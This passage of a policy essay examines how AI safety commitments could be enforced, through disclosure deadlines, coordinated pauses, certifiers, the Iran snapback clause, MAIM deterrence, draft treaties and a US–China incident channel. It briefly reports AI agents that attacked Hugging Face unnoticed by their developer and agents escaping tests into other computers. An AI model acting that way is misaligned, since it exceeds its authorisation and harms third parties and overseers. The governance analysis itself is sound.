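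Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, want to make reporting flaws in AI models routine. They propose a standard report form, and programmes in which developers accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. They also propose a shared centre to pass reports on to every developer affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

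These proposals adopt software security's reporting system more fully than its deadline. A software vendor can usually repair a faulty line of code within 90 days. An AI developer may block one way around a model's safeguards in an afternoon but not know how to block all the similar ones. It is then unclear what would count as a fix, so the researcher cannot simply check whether the developer has made one.

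Publishing may also do more harm. In Project Zero's figures, about 18 flaws were fixed on time for every one that missed its deadline. Even if the deadline caused all 18 fixes, publishing would be worthwhile only if exposing one unfixed flaw did less than 18 times the harm that one timely fix prevented. If developers could fix only half of the flaws in time, the ratio would fall to one to one. Publishing a method of getting help with a biological weapon could be indefensible at almost any ratio. Waiting 90 days would not help if the model's weights are public, because the developer cannot repair the copies that other people hold.

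Project Zero's 2025 change suggests a compromise. The researcher could announce on day 7 that a named developer has received a report about a serious flaw, and give the deadline. If the developer missed the deadline, the researcher would say so publicly and send the technical details to a government testing body and to other affected developers. In the invented case, customers and regulators would learn about the leaky environment, but a thief would not learn how to get in. The threat would be milder than full publication, but the researcher would be more willing to carry it out.

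Researchers can commit to publishing an ignored warning after a deadline only if they are free to speak. An outside tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may need the developer's permission to say anything, so the contract should allow publication after the deadline.

### Pausing together

A developer that stops alone worries about the ones that don't. While OpenAI was pausing its work in August and September, Anthropic continued to release models. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers stop together, in five steps:

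1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain work.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. They study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Each resumes only when it meets an agreed safety threshold.

A halt can cost a developer much less if its rivals stop too. Suppose that half of the €50 million the hypothetical developer loses in a week's halt is business that goes to rivals. In a joint halt, it would lose only €25 million. If it had to pay for the full €10 billion of damage, it would then stop when the weekly risk of that damage reached 0.25%, instead of 0.5%. But a developer whose own models are safe would have to stop because of another developer's models, and might prefer to keep operating and gain the extra customers.

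Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models failed, or pause when the law requires it. An agreement would bind them more tightly than public pressure, but it could break competition law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products.

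Safety is a weaker defence in antitrust cases than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. American courts are more tolerant of joint safety standards, so an agreement to pause briefly after a failed test would have a better chance in court than a general agreement to slow down. Sharing one auditor would reduce the secrets rivals exchange, but their agreement could still be challenged.

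Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan under antitrust law. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages, so a cautious lawyer would probably still want an exemption from Congress. A legal duty to pause avoids most of the antitrust problem because the developers wouldn't be making an agreement with each other.

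In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Their agreement does not commit either of them to stop when the other's model fails a test. Amodei seems to prefer involving governments too. In his second essay, he wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

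### Certificates, suppliers and staff

A private certifier can also commit itself to a response that the company knows about in advance. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. International rules require certifiers to suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, or refuses a scheduled audit. A suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If the company still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

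Losing an ISO 27001 certificate could be expensive, because many business customers ask for one. But the standard does not cover whether a model is too dangerous to train, and the certifier depends on fees from the company it might have to punish.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Certification would be voluntary and carried out by private bodies licensed by the government. A developer that ignored its certifier could lose this protection as well as its certificate. The government would have to watch for certifiers that attracted developers by being lenient, and withdraw their licences. The protection would also need to be valuable enough that developers would strongly want to keep it, which means that people harmed by certified models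 would have less chance of compensation.

Insurers can add pressure, as they do in the American nuclear industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant operators own, requires them to belong to the industry's safety institute, so an operator that leaves the institute risks losing its insurance. Frontier AI has no documented equivalent that would end a developer's cover for ignoring a warning.

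Cloud suppliers mostly reserve the right to act but don't promise to. Over several weeks, Amazon reported 98 posts that encouraged violence on Parler, a social network it hosted. It stopped hosting Parler in January 2021, but only after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler had no deadline by which to expect the cut-off. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. A cloud supplier could write a deadline into its contract with an AI developer, but it would risk losing a very large customer.

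Staff have made at least one conditional threat that worked. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for jobs Microsoft had offered them unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days. The dispute was not over a safety warning, and the employees had reason to fear that their shares would lose value if the company fell apart. A threat to resign over dangerous tests might put those shares at risk, and far fewer employees might sign it.

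## What states threaten one another with

If a developer defies a court, the judge can fine the company and jail its managers, but nobody can do that to a state. The International Court of Justice can rule against a state that has accepted its authority, but it relies on the UN Security Council to enforce the ruling. Any of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a government with a veto could protect them in the same way.

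A state can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced strict export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking machines. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day, and by the end of the month both governments had shelved their plans. In the earlier game, a commitment device had to take more than 2 points from the regulator for backing down. If retaliation took another 4 points from the regulator for following through, the device would have to take more than 6.

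A state can avoid both problems by getting the other state to accept the penalty beforehand, while that state still wants something in return. The best-documented attempt is the snapback clause of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

### How the snapback was designed

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments feared that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions off instead of whether to put them back. The text of Resolution 2231, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the steps:

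| Step in the resolution | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" | Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August |
| If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions off within 10 days, the Council's president must | The president proposed one |
| The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notice | On 19 September four members voted for it and nine against, and two abstained |
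| The process stops if the state that gave notice reports that the issue is resolved | The three countries offered a delay on conditions, which they said Iran did not meet |
| Otherwise the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day | The sanctions returned on 27 September |

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto, so one permanent member can normally block sanctions. Under the snapback, sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted, so one permanent member can restore them by vetoing that resolution. The Syrian disarmament deal had no such clause, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

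A participant could start the process with a letter saying only that it believed there had been a serious breach, so nobody could stop it by disputing the evidence. This made the trigger easy to verify, but it also gave a single government great power. The clause also assured Iran that it could end the process by satisfying whoever had given notice. The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, provided the work was consistent with the rules, which presumably made companies less nervous about trading with Iran.

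The design had two weaknesses. First, a participant could restore all of the sanctions or none of them, and Iran had announced that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its side of the agreement. Restoring them would therefore probably destroy the agreement that the threat was meant to protect. Second, the clause would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect.

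The United States was the first to try to use the clause, and it failed. It had left the agreement in May 2018 but gave notice under the clause in August 2020. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution named it as a participant and set no other condition. The remaining participants disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) recounts that the UN Secretary-General refused to proceed because of the uncertainty. The drafters had carefully defined what would trigger the clause, but had not said whether a country that had left the agreement could still invoke it.

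### The snapback in use

By 2025 Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits for six years, and in June Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. In July the three European governments offered to postpone the clause's expiry. In return, they wanted Iran to resume negotiations, meet its obligations to UN inspectors and address concerns about its enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025). The approaching expiry gave Iran a reason to stall, but it also made the European threat more believable, because if the three governments waited beyond mid-September, the 30 days would run past 18 October and they would lose the power.

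The threat had some effect. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, covering all its nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones. Russia and China said this justified a six-month extension, but their proposal failed in the Council on 26 September by the same 4–9 margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). France's delegate said that Iran still would not meet "a minimal demand", which was to reveal where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Russia's delegate said that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

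The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the notice violated the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, and that Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use it. Iran, China and Russia also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by breaking their own promises. The Europeans' conduct gave this argument some force, because in October 2023 they had kept some sanctions that the agreement required them to lift, and in 2020 they had denied the United States the same right. But the United States had announced that it was leaving the agreement, and the Europeans never did. The Europeans seem to have the better case on the wording of the resolution.

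China's political objection is harder to answer. Iran was complying with the agreement when the United States left it and restored its own sanctions. China's delegate said that this had left Iran "no choice" but to cut back its compliance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. That is an overstatement, but the snapback protected the other participants against a breach by Iran far better than it protected Iran against a breach by them.

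### Whether it worked

As a procedure, the snapback worked almost exactly as the negotiators intended. Sanctions returned on schedule, and the two permanent members that objected could not veto them.

Russia and China have since obstructed the sanctions in other ways. In April 2026 they rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor compliance, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed the extension of the panel's mandate. The committee that oversees the sanctions cannot work because its members can't agree on a chair. The sanctions still formally bind every UN member, but the Council has no experts of its own to report who is breaking them.

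The World Trade Organization has had a similar gap. Its members adopt a ruling unless all of them object, but its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that lost a case could then block the ruling by appealing to a body that wasn't sitting. An automatic rule should therefore come with automatic appointments to the bodies that run it.

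The snapback did little to change Iran's conduct. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the restored sanctions "null and void", and in November 2025 Iran ended its September agreement with the inspectors. The IAEA has said that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Inspectors have been unable to verify that stock since the June 2025 bombing (The Times of Israel, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

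The snapback can't fairly be blamed for all of this. The bombing had already made Iran less willing to admit inspectors, and another war began in 2026. American sanctions were also hurting Iran's economy before the UN sanctions returned, so the UN sanctions can't have added as much pressure as they would have in 2015.

Iran raised its uranium enrichment from the permitted 3.67% to 4.5% in 2019, then to 20% and 60% in 2021. The Europeans could have used the snapback clause to restore sanctions at each step but didn't, probably because no single step seemed worth ending the agreement for. Schelling called this kind of gradual breach salami tactics. The clause didn't provide a smaller penalty for a small breach. If it had allowed participants to restore one set of sanctions at a time, the Europeans might have acted in 2019.

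A similar clause for AI would need smaller steps for the same reason, and would also need to work faster. If the daily risk of disaster is 0.5%, the risk over a 30-day notice period is 14%, so the state concerned would have to suspend the disputed work as soon as it received the notice.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rival states have no agreement like the snapback for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that these states will respond to a dangerous project even without one. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

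A country that built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would endanger every other country if it lost control of the AI, and might be able to dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Because each government knows this, it should hesitate to start such a project. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks et al., 2025) calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

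Their escalation ladder begins with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The top rung is a threat against something other than the AI project. For this to deter anyone without starting a war, several things have to be true:

- Each side knows the other's ladder, so that it doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.
- Each can distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI services, perhaps through inspections of data centres.
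- The data centres are vulnerable to attack but far from cities, so that an attack wouldn't kill many people.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with submarines can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made this objection soon after the proposal appeared. A government therefore has to decide whether to act based on intelligence reports about a project whose danger nobody has yet seen.

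Those reports may be poor. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could miss a breakthrough or imagine one. Data centres are visible from space, but better algorithms aren't. Suppose that one in 20 of a rival's large projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The share of flagged projects that are real bids is then

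(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A government that attacked whenever its spies warned of danger would be wrong seven times out of ten. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until the victim told it, so a foreign spy agency could easily misjudge what is happening inside an AI laboratory.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replies to the critics that rivals can learn enough about big AI projects because these projects employ many people, need enormous amounts of computing and keep secrets badly. That is plausible for a project that takes years, but less so for the final months, when a government would most need to know.

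Critics also complain that MAIM's red line is vague. The paper is most concerned about AI systems that improve AI without human involvement, each generation building the next. But developers automate their research gradually, and it's unclear how much automation should provoke an attack. Obama's red line on Syrian chemical weapons shows how a target can exploit a threshold that doesn't specify a quantity. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has often worked without exact lines, and that governments can clarify them by talking to each other. Ambiguity can make a rival more cautious, but if two governments place the line differently, one of them may cross it without meaning to.

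The most serious worry is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to MAIM as an alternative to an arms race, since it would slow both sides down, but warns that it risks military conflict. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Ordinary security work to protect models from theft could therefore remove the milder options. Milder sabotage also becomes more dangerous when repeated. If each act had a 5% chance of leading to war, ten acts would together have about a 40% chance.

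Hendrycks and his co-authors don't deny the danger, but they think an unrestrained race would be worse. They also think states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, so it is better to make the rules explicit. This is their best argument, because a government that feared for its survival would consider sabotage whatever anyone had written about it. But the argument doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

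In the nearest precedent, the attacks of June 2025 damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. A state whose AI project had been sabotaged could similarly move its work somewhere harder to see, and its rivals would then know less than before. MAIM also gives a government little assurance that sabotage would stop if it abandoned its bid for superintelligence, because data centres that run hospital software look much like those that train a superintelligence. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have adopted the policy, so it is more a forecast of what they might do than a threat either can weigh.

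### What draft treaties would do to a violator

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and would track AI chips to check that nobody broke the ban. The paper describes such thresholds as guesses that need more study.

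Under the draft, a member may act against any country that it has credible evidence is developing superintelligence, including one that never signed. Its response compares with the others as follows:

| Plan | Who decides | On what evidence | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Any participant, unless the Council votes to keep the sanctions off | The participant's belief that there has been a serious breach | All the old sanctions at once | A report within 30 days that the issue is resolved, or a later Council decision |
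| MAIM | Each state for itself | Its own intelligence | Spying, sabotage, then open attack | Nothing agreed |
| MIRI's draft | Each member for itself, with a review by the treaty's council | Credible evidence, partly from inspections | Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Confirmation that the dangerous work has stopped |

MIRI's draft keeps MAIM's escalation ladder but adds rules for using it. In an emergency, a member could skip the milder steps. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the treaty's conditions, which addresses the main obstacle to threatening a state. No veto could block a response.

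The draft's weak point is that each member judges the evidence before it acts, and the review may come too late to stop it from bombing a harmless data centre by mistake. A country outside the treaty is not bound by it, so if it had nuclear weapons, it could retaliate as it liked. The draft says that its parts might end up in separate agreements, so governments could adopt the inspections and sanctions first and leave out the use of force.

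An inspection before any attack would help states gather evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, so a few allies of the suspect can't prevent it. However, governments have been reluctant to use this power, and for decades none did. They may fear that the inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused country will demand an inspection in return.

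*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes some of its principles from the same convention. The treaty it proposes would also ban AI development above a computing limit, and it calls for countries to prepare and test emergency plans. But it leaves enforcement largely to an international agency that governments would still have to negotiate. Countries may find this treaty easier to sign because they don't have to accept a penalty in advance. However, it postpones the hardest bargaining until after somebody is suspected of cheating, whereas the snapback's negotiators had wanted to finish that bargaining beforehand.

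### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, a far more modest agreement than a treaty. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text, which calls it AI.

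The announcement gave no date for opening the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share. The announcement made no demand of either country, set no deadline and included no penalty for staying silent. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could warn Beijing, but the announcement does not require it to.

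Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could go somewhat further and cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing a channel for promptly warning each other of serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), also quotes him as expecting them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These statements all concern sharing information, and they do not cover what either country would do if the other ignored a warning.

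Even sharing information requires preparation at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their developers report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely threshold is an agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's threshold if the victim were Chinese, but it might not meet Chan's. California currently gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, so a warning that relied on its law could reach Beijing two weeks late.

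In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons or otherwise risk a nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could require a call within hours of unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, even if the developer did not yet know the cause.

A working channel could prevent some of the escalation that MAIM's critics fear. If the Chinese government found American AI agents in its servers, it might take them for a covert attack, and an early call could persuade it that they had escaped from a test. The call would be more convincing if American officials could supply logs and show that they had stopped the agents, though Triolo notes that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

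VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects the September results are near the limit of what the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither government wants to make binding commitments. He still expects the talks to help each side understand the risks.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.
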